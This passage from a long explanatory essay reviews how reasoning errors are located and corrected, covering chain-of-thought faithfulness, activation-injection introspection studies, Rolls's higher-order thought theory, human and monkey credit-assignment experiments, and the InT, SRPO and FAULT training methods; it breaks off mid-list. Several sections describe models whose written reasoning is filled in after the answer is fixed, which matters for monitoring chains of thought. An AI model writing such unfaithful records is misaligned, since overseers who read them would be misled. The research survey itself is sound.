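A step with no measured effect may still be necessary. If a model would almost always work out the same subtotal, writing it down doesn't change the expected result, even though the answer depends on the subtotal. Testing a step by removing it can also mislead. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that on 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. Some of those steps may have done nothing, but others may have repeated information that was still available in the question or in other steps.

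### Asking a model about its own internal states

If the text is incomplete, one could ask the model what happened inside it. To know what the correct answer is, researchers change the model's internal activity themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the activity pattern for a concept to the hidden states of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". The production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials.

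Another experiment by Lindsey comes closer to checking a written step. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its judgement therefore drew on its earlier internal activity as well as the text. This also means that changing that activity can make the model claim it intended a step it didn't choose.

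It is less clear what the models detect. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but the researchers did not change its activity directly. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish an injection from the prompt's influence. They may have detected something unusual without being able to identify its source.

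Ferrara found that eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters showed no ability to tell whether someone had altered their computation. Over 78,000 measurements, their reports scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In two of the models, however, a simple probe detected the alteration from the same activity with 75% and 96% accuracy, so the information was present. After special training, a model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. These models are much smaller than the Claude models that Lindsey tested, so the two results don't contradict each other.

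Training appears to strongly affect how well a model detects injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, and found that suppressing the activity linked to refusing requests raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. A small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it hadn't been trained on, without increasing false alarms.

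Outside injection experiments, the evidence is also mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour could. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that apparent self-knowledge in such tests can come largely from similarity between models.

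None of these experiments tests whether a model can find a mistake in its reasoning, such as a wrong line in a proof. That is a different skill from noticing an injected concept.

### Correcting a step that did no work

An untrustworthy record can lead someone to correct the wrong thing. In the Lima example, a model wrote that Peru uses the peso and answered "peso". Suppose a direct association between Lima and the peso had already produced the answer, and the model wrote the line about Peru's currency to fit it. If someone then corrects the line to say that Peru uses the sol, the model still answers "peso" because the association hasn't changed. Training can go wrong in the same way, because penalising the line makes the model less likely to write it but doesn't necessarily weaken the association.

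Retrying from a saved prefix avoids part of this problem. The model continues from the saved text, so its success rate measures the effect of that text, whatever produced it. But if the association is strong, retries from before the currency line will also fail, and the search will wrongly identify an earlier, correct step as the error.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested how often answers follow a corrected record. They used tasks in which a model first fills in a structured record and a fixed rule then determines the answer. In one task, the model marks each item of a chemistry rubric as true or false, and the score follows from the marks. The researchers corrected records that contained errors, introduced errors into records that were right, and then asked for a new answer.

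Across 12 models, answers usually matched the original records more often than the edited ones. In fact-checking, answers matched the model's own record 72% of the time on average, but matched both the original and the edited record only 49% of the time. The largest drop was in predicting the output of a short program. The biggest Qwen model's answers matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time.

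Ignoring a false edit can be reasonable, because the model still has the original program and may detect that the altered line is false and work out the right output anyway. That doesn't explain why models also ignored corrections. Somov and colleagues found that false edits disrupted right answers more reliably than corrections repaired wrong ones, so someone who finds and fixes the faulty step may still get the old answer.

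### Making the answer depend on the record

A chain of thought should be more trustworthy when the model can't reach the answer without it. Emmons and colleagues make this argument about monitoring, and it fits both the results on harder questions from Boppana and colleagues and another result from Brauer and colleagues. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its work on a chain of equations, each intermediate value became readable in its hidden states just before the model wrote it, so the written values appeared in the same order as the computation.

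Changing a step can test whether the answer depends on it. The clearest version of this test predicts a specific new answer, since almost any damage to a chain can change the answer somehow. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models lists of invented facts and had them follow chains of two to six facts, writing down each result. The test worked like this:

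1. Run the model normally and keep only correct solutions.
2. Change one fact in the prompt, so that one step has a different result that leads to a known different answer.
3. Run the model on the changed prompt and save its hidden states where it writes that step.
4. Copy those states into the original run at the same step, leaving the written text unchanged.
5. Check whether the model now gives the predicted new answer.

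In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answer changed as predicted in 77% of cases, compared with 11% when the researchers copied the states to a random position. Making the change at the original fact in the prompt worked in 83% of cases, so 77% was close to the method's upper limit.

Editing the written step instead gave a higher figure, 88%. The model can follow an edited line even if it hadn't relied on the original. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore recommend treating results from text edits as an upper limit.

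A long chain isn't enough to make a model rely on its steps. In a smaller Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the share of steps that the answer depended on fell from 68% in two-step chains to 30% in six-step chains, while in the larger model it stayed between 75% and 79%. These were small models on a simple lookup task, so results may differ in mathematics or programming.

Developers can also train models to rely more on their written steps. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) changed GRPO so that an attempt earned no reward if it contained too much text after the model had settled on its answer. This reduced such text by 11–100% across the paper's tests without lowering accuracy. Somov and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers that followed an edited record. On the chemistry rubrics, the share of answers that matched the record both before and after an edit rose from 52%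 to 73%, but in fact-checking it stayed at about 30%.

A more direct method is to have a separate program compute the answer from the record. When Somov and colleagues did this, the gap between original and edited records fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. The model only had to pass the record on, so it could no longer replace the program's result with an answer it had worked out another way.

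Computing the answer from the record requires a fixed rule, which many open-ended problems don't have. It also doesn't guarantee that the record is true. A model grading with a rubric could still decide on a grade first and fill in the rubric to match. But the final grade would be computed from the rubric, so correcting a wrong entry would also correct the grade.

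## Rolls's proposal and the evidence from people and animals

Rolls's higher-order syntactic thought (HOST) theory is that people find the faulty step in a failed plan by thinking about the plan itself, and that the brain system for doing this evolved because it solves the credit assignment problem. A first-order thought is about the world, such as "it is raining", and a higher-order thought is about another thought. "Syntactic" means that the thoughts represent how symbols relate to one another, which doesn't require a spoken language.

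### The argument

Rolls had set out most of the argument by 2004, and its main steps have stayed the same since:

1. People can make plans out of several "if … then" steps and think through the consequences before acting.
2. Such plans need syntax, because the same people or things may appear in several steps in different roles.
3. If the plan fails, the failure alone doesn't show which step went wrong.
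4. Changing steps at random until something works is slow.
5. A planner who remembers the steps can use knowledge of the situation to guess which one was weakest, and then plan around it.
6. To do this, the planner needs thoughts that can handle the symbols and relations in the original plan.
7. A brain system with this ability would be useful enough for evolution to favour it.

*Consciousness, Decision-Making and Neural Computation* (Rolls, 2011) opens with the third step of the argument, the question of how anyone knows which part of a failed plan contains the error. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) covers the whole argument in a few sentences, from the faulty step to the need for higher-order thoughts with syntax.

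The second and sixth steps depend on a problem about how neurons represent relations. If one group of neurons represents A, another represents B, and both are active, their activity alone doesn't show whether A acts on B or B acts on A. A system that reviews the plan has to keep track of which acts on which, or it might blame B for something that A was supposed to do.

Rolls gives an example from mental arithmetic in which a person multiplies each number in a list by 2 to the power of its position, hears that there is an error somewhere, and thinks back to find it. For the list 3, 5, 2, the correct results are 6, 20 and 16. Someone who answers 6, 10, 16 can go back over the steps and notice that they multiplied the 5 by 2 instead of 4. Remembering the steps and knowing the rule is enough to find the mistake, even though the feedback didn't identify which step was wrong.

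Arithmetic is easier to check than the A-B-C plan, because anyone who knows the rule can work out the right value at every step. A planner who didn't see what B did can only judge which step was most likely to fail. The fifth step of the argument therefore covers two methods, recalculating a step and estimating its reliability.

How the brain would do either is still unclear. In 2011, Rolls suggested that part of the prefrontal cortex stores the items while a separate processor, perhaps near the language region called Broca's area, rearranges them. If so, damage to the store should reduce how many items a person can handle but leave intact the ability to rearrange them and check the result. By 2020, Rolls and colleagues had a working network model of how neurons might implement syntax, but it handled only simple subject-verb-object sentences and didn't find errors in plans.

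### Plans used once and habits

Rolls restricts the argument to plans that someone uses once. A rule such as "if the light is yellow, choose left" is different, because an animal can learn it gradually from many rewards. Over enough trials, the correct response succeeds more often than the wrong one, so the animal doesn't need to work out what caused any particular failure.

A well-learned habit may no longer depend on its goal. Rolls describes a standard test in which researchers let an animal eat a food until it no longer wants it. Early in training, the animal then stops working for that food, but after long training it keeps responding because the stimulus now triggers the response directly. New experience can still change a habit, but too slowly to help with a one-off plan.

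According to Rolls, a one-layer neural network can use reward directly to correct its responses. A multilayer network can learn very complex tasks, but only with hundreds of training trials and an explicit teaching signal. A plan carried out once has neither, so the planner has to recall the steps and reason about them.

The comparison is helpful but loose, since even a one-layer network has the same problem as the planner when it makes ten choices for one reward. The plan is hard to correct mainly because several steps share a single reward, and the number of layers matters less.

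Trained networks are also more flexible than this comparison suggests. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (Sandbrink and Summerfield, 2024) reviews networks that adapt to new tasks through changes in their activity, while their weights stay fixed. For example, a network trained to compare each item with the one two or four places earlier can also learn to compare it with the one three places earlier, just from the recent sequence of items, actions and outcomes. Adapting in this way isn't the same as diagnosing a failed plan, however.

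### The further claim about consciousness

The argument so far is about computation and doesn't require any view about consciousness. Rolls also claims that it feels like something to be a system that thinks about its own thoughts in this way, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. In Rolls's view, colours, pains and emotions feel like something because they enter the same system, since people sometimes need to reason about them. Rolls considers this simpler than supposing that they could take part in conscious planning and remain unfelt.

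Rolls supports this claim mainly by appealing to plausibility, asking whether we can imagine thinking about and correcting our own plans without it feeling like anything. Many readers will find this hard to imagine, but that doesn't explain why the processing produces a feeling. In 2004, Rolls admitted an element of "mystery" here. The 2020 version calls the feeling an emergent property but doesn't explain why it emerges.

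In 2011, Rolls went further and said that the feeling is a necessary property of this kind of processing. If so, there could be no philosophical "zombie" that reviewed its plans exactly as we do but felt nothing. That conclusion follows from the theory, so it can't also be evidence for it.

The feeling may not help find the faulty step, either. Rolls argues that causes operate within a level of description, so one computational step leads to the next, as does one pattern of neural firing. On this view, the computations solve the credit assignment problem at their own level, "not at the level of subjective experience". Even if the theory is right, then, the usefulness of finding faulty steps explains why the computation evolved, but it explains the feeling only if the feeling always accompanies the computation.

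When a face appears for 16 milliseconds and another image immediately replaces it, people aren't conscious of having seen the face, but they can still identify it more often than chance. To explain this, Rolls suggests that conscious processing has a higher threshold because it is slow and serial, and weak signals that might be noise shouldn't interrupt it. That is reasonable, but any slow serial system would benefit from such a threshold, whether or not it corrected plans.

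In experiments by Benjamin Libet and others, people seem to become conscious of a decision measurably later than they make it. According to Rolls's theory, this happens because another brain system makes the decision and the conscious system only comments on it. Rolls predicts that in a task requiring several steps of reasoning, the conscious system would make the decision itself, so the time people report should more closely match other evidence of when they decided. Such a result would help show when reasoning is conscious, but not whether correcting plans is what makes it conscious.

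Rolls calls the evidence circumstantial and expects that it may remain so. In 2004, Rolls noted that researchers have no agreed criteria for judging whether a theory of consciousness is right. Rolls said it would count against this theory if people could recall past events and compare them with the present, yet denied being conscious. Few people seem likely to say that. The 2025 paper describes the proposed link between the brain's emotional and syntactic systems and felt emotion as "a hypothesis only", and adds that nobody should draw practical conclusions from it.

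### Whether the planner has to think about thoughts

The philosopher David Rosenthal has a different higher-order theory, in which a mental state is conscious because the person has a thought about being in that state. Rosenthal doubts that this awareness adds much useful function. Sometimes the solution to a problem comes to mind without any conscious reasoning, which suggests that the brain both produced it and checked the steps unconsciously.

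"Higher-order thought" means different things in the two theories. In Rosenthal's theory, it can be as simple as "I am thinking that B will do Y". That thought makes me aware of my belief but doesn't test it. In the HOST theory, it is more like "my assumption about B was the weak part of the plan". The second kind could be useful even if the first kind is not. Rolls also accepts that not all higher-order thoughts have to be conscious, so on his account the thought that finds the error could be unconscious.

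George Seli objects to Rolls more directly in *The utility of conscious thinking on higher-order theory* (2012). He argues that representing one's own thoughts doesn't improve the thinking they are part of, but allows one to reason about the act of thinking. For instance, someone stuck on a proof might notice that they keep repeating the same steps and decide to take a break. This kind of assessment is especially useful during difficult thinking, which would explain why difficult thinking is usually conscious, even if consciousness doesn't improve the inferences themselves.

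Seli (2013), in *The Causal Role of State Consciousness*, adds that a property can necessarily accompany a process without affecting it. So even if the feeling is a necessary property of higher-order processing, it could still be a side effect.

Seli's view also raises a problem for the sixth step of the argument. "Did B do Y?" is a question about B, so a planner can ask it, phone B and revise the plan without having any thoughts about thoughts. A planner can also ask "Is 5 × 4 equal to 10?" without having such thoughts, because that question is about numbers.

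However, the planner first has to know that the plan depended on B, which it can find only in the plan itself. Rolls says that the system must recall its earlier plans and, in a sense, report them to itself. This is the most convincing part of the case for higher-order thought. It supports a system that can retrieve its own plan and treat each step as something that might be false. Whether this counts as "thinking about a thought" is partly a matter of definition, but the system solves the credit assignment problem either way.

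### Checking programs and grounded symbols

Ordinary software can also check other software. Rolls considered this in 2004 and replied that a supervisory program shouldn't count as having higher-order thoughts if it only applies fixed rules to a system whose symbols aren't grounded, meaning that they don't refer to things in the world. For Rolls, the supervised system must act on the world and receive information about the results, and the supervisor must understand what that system was trying to do.

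Rolls suggests that in people, grounding comes from goals that genes specify, such as getting food and avoiding pain. A reasoning system with unrelated goals would keep conflicting with the emotional system, and evolution would probably not have favoured it.

This reply is mainly about which systems are conscious. It doesn't show that a fixed rule can't find a faulty step. A program that recalculates every line will find the error in 6, 10, 16, even if the list is new to it. The credit assignment problem arises in this form only when the plan is new, but an existing, completely mechanical method can still check that plan.

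Grounding does matter for finding some errors, for a practical reason that has nothing to do with feelings. A checker with no access to the world can detect that two steps contradict each other or that a calculation is wrong, but it can't detect that B stayed at home. To find that error, it needs either information about what B did or a good estimate of how reliable B is.

Rolls doesn't rule out conscious computers. If a computer could correct its own one-off thoughts, with symbols grounded in the real world, then on the face of it the process would be conscious. But even if someone built such a system and confirmed that it finds faulty steps, they would still have no independent way of checking whether it feels anything.

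Rolls also helped to develop a model of a simpler form of monitoring. In this model, one network makes a decision through competition between two groups of neurons. If the evidence supports the winning group, its neurons fire especially fast. A second network compares this firing with a reference signal to determine whether confidence in the decision is high or low. If it is low, the second network can abort the attempt or change the strategy.

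Because this model works with two fairly simple networks and no syntax, Rolls argues that such monitoring may have little to do with consciousness. But confidence can also help assign blame, as experiments with people and monkeys show. These experiments test parts of the computational argument, but not the claim about consciousness.

### Misjudged evidence or a changed rule

Purcell and Kiani (2016) asked people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and respond according to a rule that changed every few trials without warning. Some dot patterns were much harder to judge than others. After a failure, people had to work out whether they had misjudged the dots or the rule had changed.

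To see why difficulty matters, suppose there is a 10% chance that the rule has changed before a given trial. The answer is right only if the person has both judged the dots correctly and used the current rule. With invented error rates for easy and hard patterns, the probabilities are:

| Dots | Chance of misjudging them | Chance of failure | Chance that the rule had changed, given a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
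| Easy | 2% | 11.8% | 85% |
| Hard | 40% | 46% | 22% |

A person who fails on an easy pattern should suspect that the rule has changed, while one who fails on a hard pattern should suspect that they misread it. If they keep the old rule and fail on a second hard pattern, the chance that the rule has changed rises to about 51%, assuming the same 10% risk of a change before each trial and no change back.

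People followed this logic. They treated a failure as evidence that the rule had changed, and gave it more weight when they thought they had judged the dots correctly. They added up this evidence over several trials and switched rules once it was strong enough.

Sarafyazd and Jazayeri (2019) studied the same problem in monkeys that had to judge the length of a time interval and respond according to one of two rules. Again, a monkey could fail because it misjudged the interval or because the rule had changed without warning. Neurons in two areas of the frontal cortex carried evidence that the rule had changed. Interfering with activity in these areas showed that one of them, the anterior cingulate cortex, was directly involved in inferring the change.

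Both studies support the fifth step of the argument. People and monkeys can use what they know about each part's reliability to decide which part of a task to blame, as in the earlier chain with one weak step.

But the studies also suggest that this ability can be quite simple. A failure had only two possible causes, and a confidence signal like the one in the two-network model could supply much of the information needed to choose between them. Monkeys can do this without human language, though Rolls leaves open how far other primates can manipulate symbols. The task also repeated over many trials, so a practised rule such as "switch after a confident failure" could have produced the behaviour. The HOST theory distinguishes such rules from one-off reasoning, so these results don't show that finding a weak link requires one-off reasoning.

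In a closer test, an experimenter would give people a new plan with four or five steps, let it fail once, and ask which step they blame. The experimenter could vary how reliable each step was and whether people could still remember the steps. If the theory is right, people should be much worse at identifying the failed step when they have forgotten the plan, or when a second task occupies their capacity for syntax.

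To identify which step failed, a brain has to represent the steps separately. *Serial, parallel and hierarchical decision making in primates* supports the idea that it does so in a task with a small decision tree, where one choice leads to another. The brain first gathered evidence for several of the smaller decisions in parallel, and an overall strategy formed afterwards. A simpler explanation, in which only the possible final movements compete, didn't fit the data. This shows that the parts of a decision can remain distinct while the brain is making it, but the analysis didn't cover what happens after a failure.

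### Giving credit to something unseen

In *Efficiency and prioritization of inference-based credit assignment*, Moran, Dayan and Dolan (2021) tested whether people can work out afterwards what earned a reward. They compare this to authors guessing who an anonymous reviewer is, then recommending or avoiding that person in future.

Forty participants learned the favourite animal and vegetable of four cartoon people. Each animal and each vegetable was the favourite of two people, but no two people had the same pair. For example, a woman might like the monkey and the garlic, while a bearded man might like the monkey and a different vegetable. Participants practised until they could answer every question about these preferences correctly.

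They then made 360 choices in ten blocks. Each trial worked like this:

1. The participant had two seconds to choose one of two people.
2. That person's favourite animal and vegetable appeared one after the other, in random order.
3. Each came with either a coin worth £1 or nothing. The chance of a coin was different for each animal and vegetable, between 20% and 80%, and stayed the same throughout a block.

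Both items were visible in a third of the trials. A curtain hid the second item in another third and the first item in the rest. The participant always saw whether each item had earned a coin.

The last of these conditions required participants to look back. Suppose a participant chose the woman, saw a curtain and a coin, and then saw the garlic with no coin. When the coin appeared, the curtain could have been hiding either the monkey or the garlic. After seeing the garlic, the participant could work out that it had hidden the monkey, but had to remember the coin to give the monkey credit for it.

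The next choice showed what the participant had credited. If it was between the bearded man, who also liked the monkey, and a child who shared neither item with the woman, a participant who had credited the monkey should lean towards the man. One who had learned only that choosing the woman led to a reward would have no reason to prefer either.

Participants did lean towards the person who shared the rewarded item. Moran and colleagues found no significant loss of credit for the first item when it had been hidden, so people could infer it and learn from it. But the second item, though in plain view, received less credit when the first had been hidden than when both were visible. When only the second item was hidden, inferring it caused no detectable loss of credit, perhaps because participants could work out what it was before it appeared.

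Surprisingly, people gave the visible item less credit than the hidden one, perhaps because inferring the hidden item drew attention to it. The statistical evidence for this pattern is modest, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.045, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The evidence that people gave credit to particular items at all is far stronger.

The study supports the idea that remembered events and knowledge of a task's structure can direct credit to something that was never visible. It also suggests that this takes effort, and that other learning can suffer when the brain has to look back. Participants also gave credit to the person they had chosen, whatever that person's favourites were, and the best computer model of their behaviour required both kinds of learning.

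The task didn't include the hardest part of the A-B-C problem, though, where the planner knows what all the steps were and has to work out which one failed. Each item had its own reward, so participants knew which event had succeeded and had to work out what it was. The preferences were also well practised, with hundreds of trials using the same four people.

### Errors noticed before any feedback

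The brain can sometimes detect an error as it happens. Sandbrink and Summerfield describe signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain's midline, that respond during an inappropriate action, before any outside feedback arrives. These signals predict later changes in behaviour. If the brain could store such a signal with the step that triggered it, a later failure would be much easier to explain, because that step would already be marked as a possible error.

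People also correct themselves in the middle of an action. In *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* (Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues, 2012), 14 people judged the direction of a moving pattern, choosing from either two or four possible answers. Sometimes they started moving towards one answer and then switched to another. These changes of mind improved their final performance, especially at intermediate difficulty, and were about equally common with two and four answers.

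This shows that an early decision can still be corrected. But each trial had only one judgement to correct, and evidence still being processed could have changed the answer without any thought about the first decision.

Assigning blame also involves judging how much control a person had. Sandbrink and Summerfield give the example of a tennis player who keeps missing serves. More training will help if the problem is lack of practice, but not if it is the wind. The medial prefrontal cortex may help with this judgment by detecting mismatches between the action someone intended and the one they carried out.

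A task called "observe or bet" tests how well a learner accounts for its own level of control. On each trial, the learner either watches how an option turns out without earning anything, or bets on an option without seeing the reward. Sometimes the task randomly replaces the option the learner bet on. The more often this happens, the less useful observing is, because knowing the best option helps less when the learner can't reliably choose it.

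Sandbrink and Summerfield report that standard networks failed to adapt to how much control they had. Networks did adapt when they had one additional unit trained to predict how often their choices would take effect, and their behaviour resembled that of people. This form of self-monitoring is very simple, since it consists of a single number and requires no syntax, but it changed what the networks could learn to do.

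These signals can help when the error lies in the learner's own action or judgement, but they are less useful when a step rests on a false belief about someone else. In the A-B-C example, the planner may carry out every part of the plan as intended, with no mismatch to detect, while B doesn't do Y.

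## Language models that diagnose their own failed attempts

A language model that fails a problem has a written record of its steps, unlike the planner in Rolls's example. A developer can show the model these steps, tell it that the answer was wrong and ask it to name the first faulty step. Researchers call this self-localisation. Three training methods from 2026, InT, SRPO and FAULT, use it to decide which steps training should change, so they depend on how well models can find their own errors.

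### How well models find errors

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models struggled to check their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to correct it often made the results worse. In 2024, Tyen and colleagues separated finding an error from fixing it. Models were poor at finding errors but could fix them once told where they were. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that this ability to fix errors is unsurprising, since continuing from the correct steps before the error takes only the skills the model used in its first attempt.

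Models also overlook more errors in their own work than in other people's or other models'. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the open model QwQ 32B recognised the flaws in 44.1% of another model's flawed solutions but only 17.3% of its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured a "blind spot", the share of errors that a model could correct in outside text but left uncorrected in its own output. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Lack of knowledge can't explain these misses, since the models could correct the errors in outside text.

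More recent tests show that models still have trouble finding the first error in long records and noticing missing premises. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models on records of agents using software tools. On the longest quarter of these records, the models' accuracy at identifying the first error fell by 11–22 percentage points, while their accuracy at judging individual steps fell by 4–13. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked reasoning about images. Like human readers, they had the most trouble noticing a missing premise, which, unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, doesn't appear in the text.

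Models locate errors in their solutions better when the steps are clearly separated. Samanta and colleagues told eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, to write one observation, calculation or deduction per paragraph. They then numbered the paragraphs and asked each model to name the first error in failed solutions. They counted the text before the error it named as a clean prefix if that text contained no errors, as judged by three Claude models. Depending on the model, 36–90% of choices gave a clean prefix, compared with 17–67% when the model saw the same solution as continuous text. New continuations from clean prefixes succeeded 2.7 times as often as those from faulty ones. All three judges agreed on the faulty step in only 68% of cases, so these figures are approximate.

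The task is harder when nobody tells the model whether its answer was right. In the same study, models flagged 76% of wrong answers but also 25% of right ones. Checking and retrying corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of initially right ones wrong. At those rates, a model that started with more than about 73% of its answers right would become less accurate. This problem doesn't arise during training if a program can check the final answer.

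### InT: replacing the first faulty step

In InT (short for "intervention training"), Yang and colleagues give the model a reference solution, often one written by a person. The method has six steps:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. It compares its attempt with the reference and lists the steps that look wrong.
3. It writes a replacement for the first of them. Replacements are usually under 200 tokens long, while a full attempt averages nearly 7,000.
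4. The researchers discard any replacement that contains the final answer. They sample 32 continuations from each of the others and keep those with at least one success.
5. The model trains to reproduce its original steps up to the error, followed by the replacement.
6. Ordinary GRPO training on final answers follows.

To test the replacements, Yang and colleagues took 334 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed 128 times in a row. They then sampled new continuations from different starting points:

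| Text the model continued from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| The steps before the error | 0.073% | 31 |
| Those steps and the original faulty step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Those steps and a replacement written without the reference | 0.171% | 47 |
| Those steps and a replacement written with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |

Going back to just before the error barely helped, because the model almost always failed again from there. It could rarely write a better step without the reference, and the success rate was about nine times as high with it.

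The published counts and percentages are not quite consistent. If 29 of the 334 problems had at least one success in 32 continuations, the success rate must have been at least 0.27%, but the published rate is 0.07%. Both measures rank the starting points in the same order, but the counts suggest a smaller gain, from 29 problems to 80.

Yang and colleagues also tested which parts of a corrected attempt the model should copy. After training on the early steps and the replacement, it solved 202 of 235 problems. Leaving out the early steps reduced this to 162, probably because the model began its solutions differently and the replacement didn't fit. Training on the successful continuation as well as the early steps and the replacement reduced the number solved to 111. They suggest that copying a whole solution makes the model less likely to explore others in the later GRPO training.

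After all six steps, the model scored 25.6% on 40 olympiad-style problems, nearly 14 points above the untrained model. GRPO alone reached 23.5%, so InT added only about two points. Averaged over four tests, the scores were 34.9 with InT, 32.0 with GRPO alone and 25.1 with no training.

Training directly on the reference solutions and then using GRPO gave an average of 21.2, which is worse than no training. The reference solutions were very different from the text the model normally writes, and training on them made its later output more random. InT changes one short step and keeps the rest in the model's own style.

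### SRPO: returning to the model's own choice of step

A second method needs no reference solution. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) call it Self-Reset Policy Optimization, or SRPO. For each training problem, it works like this:

1. The model writes attempts in clearly separated steps until one of them fails.
2. It reads the failed attempt and names the first wrong step.
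3. Software resets to the prefix before that step, and the model writes four new continuations.
4. Each continuation gets a reward for its final answer and an advantage relative to the average of the four.
5. Training changes the probabilities of the tokens in the new continuations and leaves out the prefix. The model also trains on four complete attempts in the usual way.

All four continuations share the prefix, so the prefix can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. Their advantages add up to zero, so most of the credit or blame for the prefix would cancel out anyway. Leaving the prefix out also gives each remaining token more weight, because SRPO averages each update over the tokens it trains on.

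For comparison, Samanta and colleagues tested Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO), which is the same except that it returns to a randomly chosen step.

### Why targeted resets should beat random ones

A theorem in the SRPO paper compares random resets with resets chosen by a perfect oracle. A point in a chain is improvable if some next step would raise the expected reward there by at least τ. The theorem uses p for the share of improvable points in the model's own attempts and assumes there is almost nothing to gain at the others.

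The theorem concerns an older method called conservative policy iteration. It returns to various points, tries next steps at random and lets the model finish from there, in order to estimate which next step is best. The new policy then takes the best step with a small probability α and otherwise behaves as before. If A is the average gain per point from taking the best step, the expected total reward rises by at least

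αHA − ½α²H³R

where H is the number of steps and R is the largest possible reward per step. The first term is the benefit. The second allows for the fact that a changed policy reaches different points, where the old estimates may no longer hold. The best choice of α is A / (H²R), which guarantees an improvement of A² / (2HR).

With random resets, A can be as low as τp, because most of the points have nothing to offer. The guaranteed improvement is then

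τ²p² / (2HR)

With the oracle, the policy changes only at improvable points. It therefore drifts less, and the second term shrinks in proportion to p. The lower bound becomes

αHpτ − α²H³Rp

and the best α now guarantees

τ²p / (4HR)

This is 1/(2p) times the guarantee for random resets. If one point in ten is improvable, the guaranteed improvement is five times as large. The oracle also saves samples. Random resets have to detect an average gain of only τp among the noise, while targeted resets have to detect a gain of τ, which takes fewer samples by a factor of p². For p = 0.1, that is a hundredth as many. (The full theorem also allows for estimation errors. This makes both guarantees four times smaller but leaves their ratio unchanged.)

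These guarantees cover only a single update and assume an oracle that is never wrong. The required number of samples also grows with the number of possible next steps, which is enormous when a step is a paragraph of text. The theorem's method tries all next steps equally often, whereas SRPO can try only those the model writes. In the InT experiment, for example, better steps existed for many of the problems, but the model hardly ever wrote them after returning to the right place.

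### What SRPO achieved

Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten sets of questions. SRPO had the best result on seven sets with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. These are some of the scores, with the standard deviation across three training runs:

| Model and test | GRPO | RRPO (random step) | SRPO (model's choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
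| Qwen, olympiad mathematics | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen, common sense | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |
| OLMo, StrategyQA | 62.0 ± 4.6 | 68.1 ± 0.1 | 66.6 ± 2.5 |
| OLMo, common sense | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 74.8 ± 1.0 |
| OLMo, physics | 42.3 ± 5.4 | 33.9 ± 12.1 | 54.5 ± 2.0 |

None of the three methods raised Qwen's score on the kind of problem it trained on above the 26.0 it had before training. It improved on other subjects, and it is unclear why. Some scores also vary so much between runs that three runs aren't enough to tell which method is better. For Qwen on physics, the difference between SRPO and RRPO is about half of either method's standard deviation. The physics result for OLMo is much more convincing.

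The results were clearer in programming. OLMo trained on 383 problems, and the researchers tested it on the same problems with unit tests it hadn't trained on. SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO and finished higher, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO. The gain here therefore came from choosing the step rather than from resetting itself.

An audit of the programming runs compared the steps the model chose with those Claude Opus 4.5 marked. The chains averaged about 17 steps. About half of the model's choices fell at or before the step Claude marked, which left a prefix without the error. The rest fell after it, so the error stayed in the prefix. At least one of the four continuations succeeded from 28.7% of the prefixes without the error and 16.3% of those with it.

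A clean prefix doesn't prove that the model found the error, because always returning to step 1 would give a clean prefix every time. But the model's choices clustered in the early middle of the chain, and its success rate fell steadily as it chose steps further past the one Claude chose. Even when the prefix was clean, all four continuations failed 71% of the time. With a yes-or-no reward, the model would have learned nothing from those groups of four. But the reward in this test was the share of unit tests passed, which can differ between failed programs.

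### FAULT: putting a price on each error

When all the attempts at a problem fail, the final rewards are equal, but the errors may differ. FAULT, the method that Zhu and colleagues developed for agents, uses those differences. It starts with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which reads attempts by the smaller model and records the type of each error, the step where it occurred and an exact quotation from that step. A program rejects any record whose quotation doesn't appear in the cited step, and 95.4% pass. The smaller model then trains to write such records itself. From then on, training repeats these steps:

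1. The model makes eight attempts at a task.
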